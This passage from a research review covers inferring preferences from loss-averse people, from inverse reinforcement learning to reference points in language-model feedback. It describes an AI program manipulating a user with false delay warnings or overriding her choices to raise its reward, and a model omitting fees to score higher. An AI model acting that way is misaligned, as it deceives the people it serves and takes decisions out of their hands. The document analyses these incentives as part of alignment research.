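1. Choose starting values for the weights and exponents.
2. Calculate Q and the choice probabilities that follow from it.
3. Calculate the gradient and adjust the parameters to make the observed choices more probable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the fit stops improving.

This can end at a poor solution that no small change would improve, so in the grid-world tests Ratliff and Mazumdar ran the algorithm from five random starting points and kept the best result.

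#### The grid world and the ride-sharing passengers

The first test used a small grid world. Most squares gave a reward of 0.1, some gave −0.1, and the task ended when the agent reached a square worth +1 or −1. Each move went in the intended direction 93% of the time and in one of seven other directions the rest of the time. Ratliff and Mazumdar simulated agents with different gain-loss functions, from risk-seeking to strongly loss averse, and fitted the model to their routes.

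In the main comparison, the agent weighed losses twice as heavily as gains, with exponents of 0.9 for losses and 0.7 for gains. From 10,000 trajectories, a learner using the right family of functions matched the agent's policy with an average error of 0.015, so in a typical state its predicted probability for any action was off by at most about 1.5 percentage points. The smoothed function did equally well and was much faster to fit. A learner using an exponential curve, which Ratliff and Mazumdar call entropic, had an error of 0.054. That curve bends the same way everywhere, so it cannot treat gains and losses differently. In a separate test, quadrupling the data appeared to roughly halve the error.

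In the second test, Ratliff and Mazumdar simulated ride-sharing passengers in Washington, D.C., who could accept the current fare or wait for a better one. The simulation used real travel times and real Uber prices from two weeks in November 2016. Waiting had a fixed cost, and a ride was worth less the longer the passenger waited for it. More loss-averse passengers were more likely to take the ride. The errors were again small, between 0.006 and 0.013 for learners that used the usual prospect-theory function.

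In both tests, the learner was given the true rewards and had to estimate only the gain-loss function. Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues acknowledge in an earlier paper on the method, *Gradient–Based Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, that this is a different problem from inferring a reward. The learner also didn't have to find the reference point, which Ratliff and Mazumdar set to zero. Because v applies to the temporal difference, zero means the person's current estimate, and an outcome is a gain if it is better than that. Adding a constant to the reference point would lower every Q by the same amount in a task that continues indefinitely, leaving behaviour unchanged. The method therefore assumes a rule for the reference point and cannot discover that someone is comparing outcomes with a goal or with last month's route. In the journal version, Ratliff and Mazumdar (2019) list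 estimating the reference point among the open questions.

They also scored how well the learner matched the agent's policy in the environment where it had observed the agent. Even the exponential curve, which had the wrong shape, reproduced the agent's most likely route. In the earlier paper by Mazumdar and colleagues, an exponential curve gave the right route and a logarithmic curve gave the wrong one, although the exponential curve's average error was more than four times as large. Neither measure shows whether the fitted function would predict behaviour in a different grid.

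In *Learning prospect theory value function and reference point*, Nar, Ratliff and Sastry (2017) learn both the reference point and the gain-loss function of someone making a sequence of decisions. If the reward is unknown too, the data must still meet the requirements above, because a constant in the reference point can cancel one in the reward.

### Prospect theory fitted to drivers and cup stackers

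In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) fitted prospect theory to real people's choices and compared it with the Boltzmann-rational model as a way for robots to predict what people will do.

In the first study, 30 people recruited online imagined returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. Running a red light would cost them $500, but stopping would make them late, and they would pay a fine for that too. The chance of the light turning red was either 95% or 5%. Kwon and colleagues also varied how much participants knew about this chance and whether they had eight seconds or unlimited time to decide. Most people chose to stop in every condition, although accelerating had the better expected outcome when the chance was 5%. Prospect theory fitted their choices much better than the Boltzmann-rational model at 5%, while the two models did equally well at 95%,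 where stopping was the better option.

The second study involved stacking cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain, while an unstable one earned 105 points but collapsed 80% of the time. The unstable tower averaged slightly more, at 21 points, but most of the 50 online participants preferred the stable one. Kwon and colleagues then had ten people build towers with the actual robot. When the robot used the Boltzmann-rational model, it predicted they would build the unstable tower and often reached for the cup they wanted. When it used a prospect theory model, it interfered less and participants finished sooner.

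These results show that a better model of choice can be useful, but they provide almost no evidence about loss aversion. The driving study involved only fines and the cup study only gains, so neither could be used to estimate λ. Diminishing sensitivity alone could explain the preference for the stable tower. With an exponent of 0.88 and no probability weighting, the stable tower has a value of 14 and the unstable one has a value of 12.

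The comparison of fit also favoured prospect theory from the start, because a Boltzmann-rational model given the rewards cannot predict that most people will choose the worse option, as with the courier's $150 bet. Prospect theory also has several more parameters, and Kwon and colleagues tested each model on the same choices they had fitted it to. They warn that the larger model could overfit when data are scarce, and that the robot needs the rewards and probabilities in advance.

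### Learning the planner from many tasks

If nobody knows which biases a person has, a learner could try to infer the planner from data instead of choosing a formula for it. This is impossible without further assumptions, because any reward can explain any behaviour if the planner can be anything, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a few assumptions would make it workable. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and also either that the learner knows the person's reward in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

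Their planner was a neural network that takes a map and a reward and produces a policy. In the first version of the method, the network learned from 7,000 simulated demonstrations with known rewards. The learner then held the network fixed and searched for the rewards that would explain another 1,000 demonstrations. In the second version, no rewards were known. The network first learned to imitate an optimal planner, and the learner then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

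Shah and colleagues tested both versions on grid worlds with 12 kinds of simulated people, including procrastinators, short-sighted planners and people who were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. They scored each inferred reward by how much true reward a perfect planner would earn by following it:

| Method | Share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Planner learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
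| Planner learned without known rewards | 86.4% |
| Planner assumed to be Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Planner assumed to be optimal | 67.0% |

All four methods used a neural network, which only approximates good planning. When the simulated person was optimal and the learner used a nearly exact planner, the inferred reward achieved 98.1%, compared with about 87% for the learned planners. The approximation therefore lowered performance more than discovering many of the biases raised it.

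The experiment also shows that prediction can be a very poor test of the inferred reward. When Shah and colleagues skipped the step of first imitating an optimal planner, acting on the inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of what was possible. But that learner predicted an optimal person's actions 72% of the time in grids with walls in new places, more often than any other method. The nearly exact planner predicted only 26%, partly because several actions were often equally good.

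None of the simulated people was loss averse. The first version of the method could in principle learn a fixed λ from tasks with known gains and losses, then use it to infer other rewards. A moving reference point would be harder to handle because the network's only inputs are the map and the reward. A commuter who took different routes in January and June, with the same roads and the same reward, would appear to have two different planners, so the network would also need her usual route as an input.

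### Separating preferences from their context

In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) assume that people's basic preferences stay the same while the situation changes how much each feature matters. For example, a person may always want a robot to avoid heat, but the robot's distance from the stove matters only when the stove is on. Their method adjusts the distance feature for the heat of the stove and then gives the adjusted feature a fixed weight, instead of learning a new reward for each temperature.

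The method separates the two parts by asking a person two kinds of questions. In the first kind, the person sees two situations and says in which one the robot better respects a particular feature, or answers "equally". In the second, the person says which situation they prefer overall. In simulations of a robot arm carrying blocks, cups and utensils, the method reached the same accuracy as earlier methods with a tenth as many overall preference questions. This count excludes the questions about features, although the earlier methods also had a preliminary round of training with the same number of questions.

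Twelve people then taught the system how far a robot should keep a utensil from a person, given the utensil's sharpness, and from a stove, given the stove's heat. They rated the results as closer to their own preferences than those of a version that ignored context, though the ratings levelled off after 50 questions per feature. Six of the 12 had roughly the same preference for sharp utensils, while the other six had five different preferences among them.

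A similar structure could represent the commuter, who gives a minute twice as much weight when she loses it as when she saves it, if the learner knew how long her trip usually takes. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues did not test reference points, but their direct questions might still help. Asking someone whether a 30-minute drive would feel fast or slow gives information about her reference point that her choices alone may not.

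### Real people with unknown rewards

No study appears to have inferred both an unknown reward and an unknown, moving reference point from real people's choices and shown that the estimates work in a new setting. Each of the closest attempts leaves out at least one of these steps. De Borger and Fosgerau used a recent trip as the reference point, while Thakral and Tô tested their moving reference point only on the kind of decisions they had fitted it to. In *Prospect Theory and Optimal Risky Choices with Goals*, people had to accumulate a set amount within a limited number of risky choices. A version of prospect theory whose reference point depended on the distance to the goal described their choices better than the alternative model, but the experimenters had set the goal.

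Work from 2026 has the same gap. *How Many Mechanisms?* selects a reference-point rule for each person and penalises rules that need more parameters, but it uses gambles with stated payoffs. Tung and colleagues studied only simulated users. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) lets a person's planning change with the situation, but only in how far ahead she looks.

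Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that earlier methods for inferring rewards from imperfect people assume that each person's policy stays fixed over time. The commuter's policy changes as she gets used to route B, even though her reward does not.

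## Whether loss aversion is a mistake or part of what people want

As the commuter gets used to route B, what she wants changes if her dislike of losses is part of her reward, but her reward stays the same if that dislike belongs to her planner. Both descriptions predict the same choices, but they can imply different routes for an assistant to choose for her. Route B saves her 10 minutes for $3, which is a good bargain if the extra weight she puts on losses is an error and a bad one if that weight is part of what she wants.

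### Why behaviour cannot decide

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) proved a general version of this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a pair: a reward function R and a planner p that turns a reward function into a policy. A pair fits the person if p(R) is the policy she follows. They proved that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner produces the policy whatever reward function it receives. The theorem holds even if the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation cannot help identify her reward function.

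Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and show that three absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be. For the commuter, they would be:

- She wants nothing and follows her routine regardless.
- She wants to do exactly what she does. Each action she takes scores 1, every other action scores 0, and she picks the highest score.
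- She wants to avoid everything she does. Each action she takes scores −1, every other action scores 0, and she picks the lowest score.

Any pair of reward and planner that fits the commuter contains enough information to generate her policy, so it cannot be much simpler than the policy. Each absurd pair consists of the policy plus a few lines of code. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner adds very little complexity. A sensible account of her choices is therefore about as simple as one in which she hates saving time and money but consistently fails to avoid it.

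The claim that sensible accounts are more complex than absurd ones is less secure, and Mindermann and Armstrong offer it as a conjecture. A full account of human bias would have to include, for instance, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the right answer is very short. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem, as Mindermann and Armstrong argue in an appendix.

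It is sensible to treat loss aversion as a mistake and also sensible to treat it as part of what people want, and we can't choose between these accounts by picking the simpler one. The first puts the instruction to double losses in the planner and the second puts it in the reward, so the two programs are almost equally long.

We therefore need something besides the choices to decide whether loss aversion belongs in the reward or the planner. Shah and colleagues' method of learning the planner without known rewards assumes that people are close to optimal, which favours putting loss aversion in the reward. Their other method learns the planner from tasks with known rewards, and would put loss aversion in the planner if whoever supplied those rewards had counted only dollars. Mindermann and Armstrong call such assumptions normative, and point out that people must share some of them, because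 people often agree about when someone is irrational.

Economists rely on similar assumptions even when they treat people as perfectly rational. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, show that no one can tell from choices alone which situations make a person better off. Someone who always shares her money when she can may enjoy giving, or she may give out of guilt and wish she had never had the option. On this view, needing an extra assumption is no reason to give up, and researchers should ask which assumptions are reasonable.

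### What extra information could decide

Suppose a man bids for chocolate in an auction where his best strategy is to bid what the chocolate is worth to him. The auctioneer reads out a random number, 60 or 0, and then describes the chocolate as "sweet" (milk) or "sour" (dark). The man bids €50 for milk chocolate after hearing 60 and €30 after hearing 0. For dark chocolate, he bids €40 and €20. At least three accounts fit:

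- Milk chocolate is worth €40 to him and dark €30, and the number shifts his bids by €10 by mistake.
- He has the same tastes, but naming a price close to a number he has just heard gives him €10 worth of satisfaction.
- He prefers dark chocolate, which is worth €40 to him against €30 for milk. The number misleads him, and so do the words, because "sweet" adds €10 to his bid and "sour" takes €10 off.

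Letting him choose the number might distinguish the first two explanations. If he enjoys matching the number, he should ask for 0 so that he can enjoy a low bid. If the number misleads him and he knows it, he should ask for one near his true valuation. But this test assumes that he wants to save money and recognises his own bias. Without these assumptions, a more elaborate reward could explain either result.

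The assistant could run a similar test on the commuter by offering to take her along route B every morning, even if she feels reluctant when she sees the price. She should accept if she considers her reluctance an error and refuse if she minds the extra cost itself. A refusal would still be ambiguous, because she might be making an error she has never noticed.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people about their own errors. Participants first reported, with money at stake, which rules of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to follow. They then chose between lotteries and could reconsider any choice that broke a rule they had endorsed. Many changed their choices to fit the rules. The reported rules and revised choices provide information that the original choices did not contain, but these judgments may not be stable. Mindermann and Armstrong cite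 a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known choice problem, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

#### Inferring mistakes from bets

In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), Kőszegi and Rabin propose inferring mistakes and preferences together, starting from an assumption that hardly anyone would dispute, such as that a person likes money equally well whichever way a coin lands. In an example from their *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, a woman can choose between two bets on the next toss after three heads in a row. One pays $120 for heads and $90 for tails, and the other pays $85 for heads and $120 for tails. She takes the second, although it pays less on average if the coin is fair, so she must believe that tails is due.

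That mistake helps reveal her tastes. After three heads, she would rather have four apples for heads and four oranges for tails than five oranges for heads and five apples for tails. She gives up a piece of fruit to get oranges on tails, which she wrongly thinks is more likely, so she must prefer oranges. An observer who assumed she was rational would have to suppose that she enjoys betting against streaks, and would learn nothing about her taste in fruit.

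Loss aversion is harder to identify as a mistake, because no coin toss can show that a λ of 2 is false. However, Kőszegi and Rabin also use bets to reveal what people believe about their own future choices. Suppose the commuter will drive route B for a month and then choose freely between A and B. Beforehand, she can bet on which she will choose and win a small sum if she is right. If she bets on A but stays on B, she was wrong about how she would adapt.

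Even when people make a mistake, the right advice depends on its cause. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who plans to give birth without anaesthetics but asks for them during labour. Her later choice is the better guide to what is good for her if she had underestimated the pain, but her earlier plan is the better guide if she lacked the self-control to carry it out.

### The case that it is a mistake

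According to one argument, people refuse good bets because they expect a loss to hurt much more than an equal gain would please them. If they are wrong, refusing costs them money without sparing them much pain.

In *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error*, Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues (2006) gave 51 students $5 each and then tossed a coin to decide whether each would win another $5 or lose $3. In a preliminary test, 16 of 21 other people had refused to risk $3 on such a bet. The students predicted that losing $3 would affect their mood more than winning $5, both immediately and ten minutes later. The winners felt about as good as they had predicted, but the losers felt better than predicted at both times. Most losers had expected to dwell on their disappointment, but afterwards they more often thought about the $2 they still had.

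In the other experiment, people played a card game and finished $4 up or $4 down. The winners were no happier than the losers, though only about 25 people played, so the study could easily have missed a difference. Kermer and colleagues concede that the $5 gift gave losers an easy way to console themselves, and that larger losses may hurt more than gains of the same size please. But they expect people to overestimate the pain of those losses too. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) describe a general tendency to overestimate how strong emotional reactions will be and how long they will last.

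Investors show the same pattern with much larger sums. *Financial Loss Aversion Illusion* (2019) reports on customers of a large British bank between 2008 and 2010, when their portfolios often rose and fell. Their ratings of expected returns implied a λ of about 2.2, but their ratings of experienced returns implied only about 1.2. Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge likewise report that people's happiness after gains and losses is unrelated to the loss aversion they show when choosing.

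One possible reply is that losses really do hurt. *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence* (Reck and Seibold, 2023) cites later research that links loss aversion to activity in the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, and finds that people become less loss averse when they regulate their emotions. This shows that emotion plays a part in loss aversion, but not that people correctly predict how strong that emotion will be. Another possible reply is that mood ratings are the wrong standard. Bernheim argues that measuring well-being directly faces serious conceptual difficulties, and would define welfare by what people choose.

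#### Judging gambles one at a time

Another argument needs no measure of feelings, because it finds people choosing less money when they could have had more. Suppose the courier, with her λ of 2, makes two decisions on the same day:

- She can refuse a bet or accept an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100. To her the bet is worth −25, so she refuses.
- She can take $100 for certain or an even chance of $240 or nothing. Both options are gains, and the gamble averages $120, so she gambles.

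Together, her choices give her an even chance of $240 or nothing. If she had accepted the bet and taken the certain $100, she would have had an even chance of $250 or nothing. She has given up $10 in the good case and gained nothing in the bad one.

Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, prove that almost anyone who judges decisions separately will fall into some trap of this kind. The only exceptions are people whose aversion to a given bet does not depend on their wealth, as with the exponential curve a learner might fit to the courier's choices. In a laboratory experiment with real money, 28% of participants chose a combination that was worse in this way, but nobody did when the experimenters presented the combined outcomes instead.

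Many people seem not to have added up the amounts, since they chose better when the options were presented in combined form. This weakens the reply that the courier feels each loss separately, so that a $100 loss hurts even if she receives another $100 the same day. But the theorem covers nearly every attitude to risk, including ordinary risk aversion, so it counts more against judging gambles one at a time than against giving losses extra weight. Someone could add up all her bets correctly and still weigh an overall loss twice as heavily as an overall gain.

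#### Market experience

If loss aversion is an error, people should make it less often as they learn. Kermer and colleagues suggest that people may find out how little losses hurt if they suffer several of the same kind in a short time. They cite the economist John List, who found in 2003 that experienced traders of sports memorabilia were much more willing than novices to swap an item he had just given them.

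Experience might also have changed the traders' reference point. In Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, intended sales do not count as losses, so these traders might be as loss averse as anyone else about things they mean to keep. People who hate parting with their possessions are also less likely to become traders.

### The case that it is a preference

The argument that loss aversion is part of what people want assumes that losses hurt more than equal gains please, and that feelings are part of what makes a choice good or bad for a person. If both are true, an assistant that ignored the pain of a loss would be ignoring something the commuter has reason to care about. Kermer and colleagues accept this reasoning, writing that it would be rational to refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $200 if the loss were severely distressing and the win only slightly pleasant.

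Their evidence challenges the first premise, at least for small sums. The investors' experienced λ was 1.2, which *Financial Loss Aversion Illusion* treats as too close to 1 to show that losses felt worse than gains felt good.

The second premise also supports less than it may seem to. If feelings matter because people have them, the assistant should count the pain the commuter will feel, which may be less than the pain she predicts. Moving from A to B is worth 4 − 3λ to her, which is −2 at the λ of 2 inferred from her choices. At the investors' experienced λ of 1.2, the move is worth +0.4, so the assistant should choose B even if it counts every loss she feels. B is better whenever λ is below about 1.33. Nobody has measured the experienced λ for tolls or commuting time, so 1.2 is only an illustration.

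People can also have practical reasons to weigh losses heavily, like the tenant who might be evicted if a loss left him short of rent. An assistant that dismissed the commuter's reluctance as a bias would miss any such reason.

### Respecting only the choices that agree

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008), Bernheim and Rangel try to avoid deciding which choices are mistakes. They consider one option better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, however the choice is framed. They prove that, under weak assumptions, this rule never ranks options in a circle, and that any rule that ranks more options must sometimes overrule the person's choices.

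Leaving random error aside, the commuter pays up to $0.20 a minute to save time and demands at least $0.80 a minute to give it up. If route B, which saves 10 minutes, cost less than $2 extra, she would choose it whichever route she was used to, so B would be better by this rule. If it cost more than $8 extra, A would be better. At any price in between, including the actual $3, she prefers the route she is used to, and the rule does not rank them.

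Bernheim and Rangel let an analyst narrow this gap by discarding choices made under conditions that confuse or manipulate people. For example, the assistant could rely only on choices between two new routes, where the commuter usually pays this price for the faster one. But discarding her choices about familiar routes requires a reason to think them less trustworthy, and whether those choices are mistakes is still in dispute.

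The rule also depends on what counts as framing. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a condition would still apply if someone else made the choice. The colour of a car passes this test because it is the same whoever picks the car. They treat a "status quo" label as framing, but hunger as a real difference in the person's situation. The commuter's being used to route A seems closer to hunger, because she would still be paying $3 more than she was used to if the assistant chose B for her. On that reading, her choices no longer conflict, because paying for B when she is used to A is a different experience from paying for it when she is used to B. Under the rule, the assistant would then keep her on A.

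### Policies that help on either view

Reck and Seibold put the dispute into a formula for welfare:

U* = u(x) + y + π · v(x, r)

Here x is the amount of some good, y is the money left for other things, and r is the reference point. The switch π is 1 if the feeling of gain or loss counts towards welfare and 0 if it is a bias. Either way, the person chooses as if π were 1.

They apply this to retirement in Germany, where many people stop working exactly at the official "normal" age even though the financial incentives do not explain it. Suppose one more year of work would give a woman income worth 30 points to her and take away leisure worth 20, plus another 20 if she counts the year as lost retirement. With a normal age of 65, she would gain 30 points and lose 40 by working the year, so she retires. If the government raises the normal age to 66, the year no longer feels like a loss, so she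 works and ends up 10 points better off. She gains the same 10 points whether π is 0 or 1, because she felt no loss before the change and feels none after it.

Someone who would have worked to 67 anyway benefits only if π is 1, because the change affects how the extra years feel but not when she retires. In this simple model, a lower reference point, which here means expecting less retirement, makes nobody worse off. Reck and Seibold conclude that raising the normal age improves welfare on either view of loss aversion. By contrast, a large bonus for retiring later is justified if early retirement is a mistake, but would push people into working too long if they really mind losing leisure.

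Taken literally, the model implies that governments should set the normal age as high as possible. Reck and Seibold give several reasons not to, including that people might stop believing in the official age and may also have a reference point for spending. In the version published in 2026, they claim benefits only for "local" increases. The conclusion also depends on people exaggerating losses instead of discounting gains. The two can produce identical choices, but if people discount gains, raising the reference point improves welfare. Reck and Seibold consider this unlikely because of evidence from brain studies.

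### Which route the assistant should choose

For the commuter, the answer depends on what happens once she is used to route B. The table shows how much better or worse B is per trip than staying on A, in points:

| View of her loss aversion | While A is her reference point | Once she is used to B |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake | +1 | +1 |
| A real feeling, added to the ordinary value of time and money | −2 | +1 |
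| All she cares about is gains and losses | −2 | 0 |

On the first view, the assistant should switch her to B at once, and on the third, it should never do so. On the second, the extra cost of the loss is 3 points per trip for as long as she feels it. If she feels it in full for T trips out of a total of N, the switch is worth

N − 3T

If the loss bothers her for 20 trips, she must make more than 60 trips to benefit from the switch. If it bothers her for five, she breaks even after 15. If the feeling fades by a tenth after each trip, she comes out ahead after 29.

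If an assistant asked the commuter how long the extra cost would bother her, she might overestimate, because people tend to overestimate how long their reactions will last. The coin-toss experiment cannot provide a better estimate, because participants who lost the toss lost $3 once, while the commuter would pay $3 more every day and might be reminded of it each time.

### The incentive to change the person

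If feelings of gain and loss count as part of the reward, a program can get more reward by lowering the commuter's expectations with false warnings than by improving her trip. After a false warning of a 20-minute delay, her ordinary trip feels like a gain of 8 points, whereas route B really improves her trip by only 1 point. Reck and Seibold suggest that this problem is partly why Kőszegi and Rabin assumed that people correctly expect what they will choose.

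False warnings would stop working once she no longer believed them. A program could instead lower her expectations by actually making her trips worse for a while, but loss aversion makes that counterproductive. If her trips became 10 minutes slower, each would feel 8 points worse until she adapted. When the program restored the old times, each would feel only 4 points better until she adapted again. If she took equally long to adapt both times, the program would lose more points than it gained.

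Judging each trip against what an accurately informed commuter would have expected would remove the reward for false warnings. Scoring only minutes and dollars would remove it too, but that amounts to treating loss aversion as a mistake. The program would then have an incentive to overrule her refusal to take B, because doing so would score 1 point more on every trip.

Mindermann and Armstrong describe this incentive in general terms. In their model, a program can leave a person alone or make her behave as a perfect maximiser of some reward Rᵃ that the program selects. Even if the probability ε that Rᵃ is what she wants is tiny, the program may gain by choosing one that is very easy to satisfy and hardly interferes with her likely reward R. The expected result of overriding her is

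ε · (best possible score on Rᵃ) + (1 − ε) · (her score on R when she pursues Rᵃ)

If the commuter is not fully rational, the program does not need an unlikely reward, because it can set Rᵃ equal to R and gain by removing her errors. Mindermann and Armstrong acknowledge that their model does not yet include self-determination, so a program would incur no penalty for taking the decision away from her.

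## Reference points in human feedback to language models

Developers of language models rely heavily on raters' choices between two answers to the same prompt. They fit a Bradley-Terry reward to these choices and train the model to write answers that score highly, so any reference point that affects the choices will also affect the model.

### What a rater might compare an answer with

One possible reference point is the other answer on the screen. Suppose one answer is more thorough, which is worth 2 points to a rater, and the other is clearer, which is worth 3. If she reads the thorough answer first and treats it as her reference point, switching to the clear one gains her 3 points of clarity and loses her 2 of thoroughness, and the loss counts as 4 when λ is 2. The total is −1, so with β = 1 she picks the clear answer 27% of the time. If she reads the clear answer first, switching to the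 thorough one gains her 2 points and loses her 3, which count as 6, so she picks the clear answer 98% of the time. If half the raters start with each answer, 63% of picks go to the clear one. The fitted reward then correctly ranks the clear answer higher, but by half a point instead of one.

Her standard might also come from answers she read earlier. After ten excellent ones, an average answer may feel like a step down. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) expect people to give too much weight to outputs they have recently judged, because nobody can picture everything a model might have written. Or a rater might compare the answer with what she expects of the system, as Kőszegi and Rabin's theory would suggest. An answer that would have impressed her from a small free model might then disappoint her from an expensive one. Finally, the answer itself may describe what will happen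 to the user as a gain or a loss.

### Right order, wrong gaps

Suppose three answers have true rewards of −1, 0 and +1, and raters with a λ of 2 judge all three from the same reference point. The table shows how the fitted reward changes with that reference point.

| Reference point | Fitted scores (worst, middle, best) | Gap between best and worst | Share of each answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|
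| −1 | 0, 1, 2 | 2 | 9.0%, 24.5%, 66.5% |
| 0 | −2, 0, 1 | 3 | 3.5%, 25.9%, 70.5% |
| +1 | −4, −2, 0 | 4 | 1.6%, 11.7%, 86.7% |

The order is always correct, but training a language model uses the gaps as well. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, because a model that pursued reward alone might stop writing grammatical text. As Ethayarajh and colleagues explain, the best policy under such a penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

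starting probability × exp(reward / τ)

where τ is the weight of the penalty. The last column of the table assumes that τ is 1 and that the model starts out equally likely to give each answer. The shares in the first row are also what the true rewards would produce.

With the reference point at +1, every answer is at or below it, so all the gaps double and the model gives the middle answer less often than it should. Doubling τ would correct this exactly. With the reference point at 0, only the gap between the worst and middle answers doubles, and no value of τ can correct that gap without distorting the other. Using a single τ for all prompts causes another problem if raters' standards vary by topic. If raters are used to excellent cooking advice and poor tax advice, the model will change more on cooking questions even where the true differences in quality are the same.

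### Wording that reverses the order

An airline cancels a $500 flight, and the passenger asks a chatbot what to do. Answer A would get her $400 back and answer B would get her $300. If each $100 is worth one point, A is better by one point. But A is worded as "you'll lose $100" and B as "you'll get $300 back". A rater who accepts both descriptions and counts losses double scores A at −2 and B at +3, and picks B 99% of the time. If both answers had mentioned only the refund, or only the loss, the rater would have favored A.

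This reversal occurs because the two answers have different reference points, and loss aversion only makes it larger. With λ = 1, A would score −1 and B would score +3, so the rater would still favour B. The reversal would depend on loss aversion if A instead described a full refund of $500 with a $150 handling fee, while B still described a refund of $300. A would then leave the passenger $50 better off than B, but a rater who counts the fee as a loss scores A at 5 − 1.5λ, which is 2 when λ is 2, and scores B at 3. She picks B 73% of the time, and would favour B at any λ above 1.33. A rater who first subtracted the fee from the refund would pick A.

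A reward fitted to picks like these would be lower for answers that mention fees. A language model could then raise its score by giving the net refund, which is harmless, by leaving out the fee, which is misleading, or by recommending B, which costs the passenger money.

### What the feedback data show

No published study appears to have estimated λ from people's ratings of language models. The nearest evidence is about wording in general. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked at a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts asked for the same thing in different words. In 71% of cases, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other, but in 17% they were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a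 request for a plan to raise the reactor's output by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

Neither version of that request describes a gain or a loss, so the result shows that wording matters but not that reference points do. Some people are also inconsistent when the wording stays the same. In a second dataset, one person saw the same exchange three times, in which the user writes "Hello" and the chatbot offers to help, and rated it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that she had no real preference about it. Her ratings could also have varied because she judged the exchange against the answers she had just read, but the researchers did not test for that.

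Rater inconsistency seems to be more than noise that would average out over many raters. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the raters judged prompts to be 13 points more harmful on average. Part of this difference may be mechanical, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But they also found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

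### Giving suspect labels less weight

The general objection to fitting β was that it treats a consistent bias as random error. Horter and colleagues avoid part of this problem by giving each label its own β. They ask a language model to estimate the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, and then set

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k · (θ − D)))

In their larger experiment, k was 30 and θ was 0.4. A label with D = 0.2 therefore gets a β of 0.998, while one with D = 0.6 gets 0.002 and has almost no influence.

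Horter and colleagues generated the labels rather than collecting them from people. They took two collections of multiple-choice questions designed to expose biases and reduced each question to a correct answer and a typical biased one. They then marked the biased answer as preferred in a fixed share of the labels, usually three out of four. They fitted a reward to these labels and used it to train Mistral-7B, a small open model. Before training, the model chose the correct answer to 42.4% of the test questions in the larger collection. The table shows how often it did so afterwards.

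| Biased labels for each correct one | β fixed at 1 | β set for each label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With a fixed β, the model learned to give the majority's mistake almost every time. When β was set separately for each label, the model did better than before training, even with five labels in six wrong, and its score on a separate test of truthfulness hardly changed. This improvement depended on judging whether each particular choice looked biased. On the smaller collection, lowering β for every label on a question that seemed likely to provoke bias produced 9.4% correct answers, no better than the 9.9% from a fixed β.

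Horter and colleagues mention loss aversion and framing among the biases that might distort feedback, but these results provide little evidence about either. The smaller collection covers eight biases, such as anchoring and the gambler's fallacy, but not loss aversion or framing. The nearest of the eight is the sunk cost fallacy, in which people persist with something because of what they have already spent on it. The larger collection covers 29 biases, and the figures in the table are averages over all of them. The improvement in accuracy over a fixed β ranged from over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judging model recognised more than 85% of the time to at most one point for the four it recognised less than 55% of the time.

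#### When nearly everyone makes the same mistake

Lowering β can reduce a label's influence but cannot reverse it. If two answers start with equal rewards, each label pulls them apart with a force proportional to its β. The fitted reward therefore favours the correct answer only if

correct labels × their β > wrong labels × their β

With three wrong labels for each correct one, the β of the correct labels must be more than three times that of the wrong ones. In the example with the handling fee, 73% of the labels are wrong, so a reasonably accurate judge could still get the better answer ranked higher.

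The example with "lose" and "get back" is much harder to correct. Out of 1,000 labels, only about seven would favour A. If the judging model misclassified even 1% of the other 993 as sound, about ten wrong labels would keep their full weight and outweigh the seven correct ones. If every label were wrong, no choice of β could help. The correction would then have to come from labels on other wordings of the same refunds, which would work only if the reward model treated the outcomes as the same.

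The judging model also needs a standard for what counts as a mistake. Horter and colleagues used questions with an answer key, and labelled examples of each bias to correct the judging model where it tended to err. A refund of $350 is better than one of $300, but there is no answer key for whether a rater is wrong to mind a small loss of thoroughness more than she enjoys an equal gain in clarity. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that overruling what people say they prefer risks paternalism.

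### Changing the question

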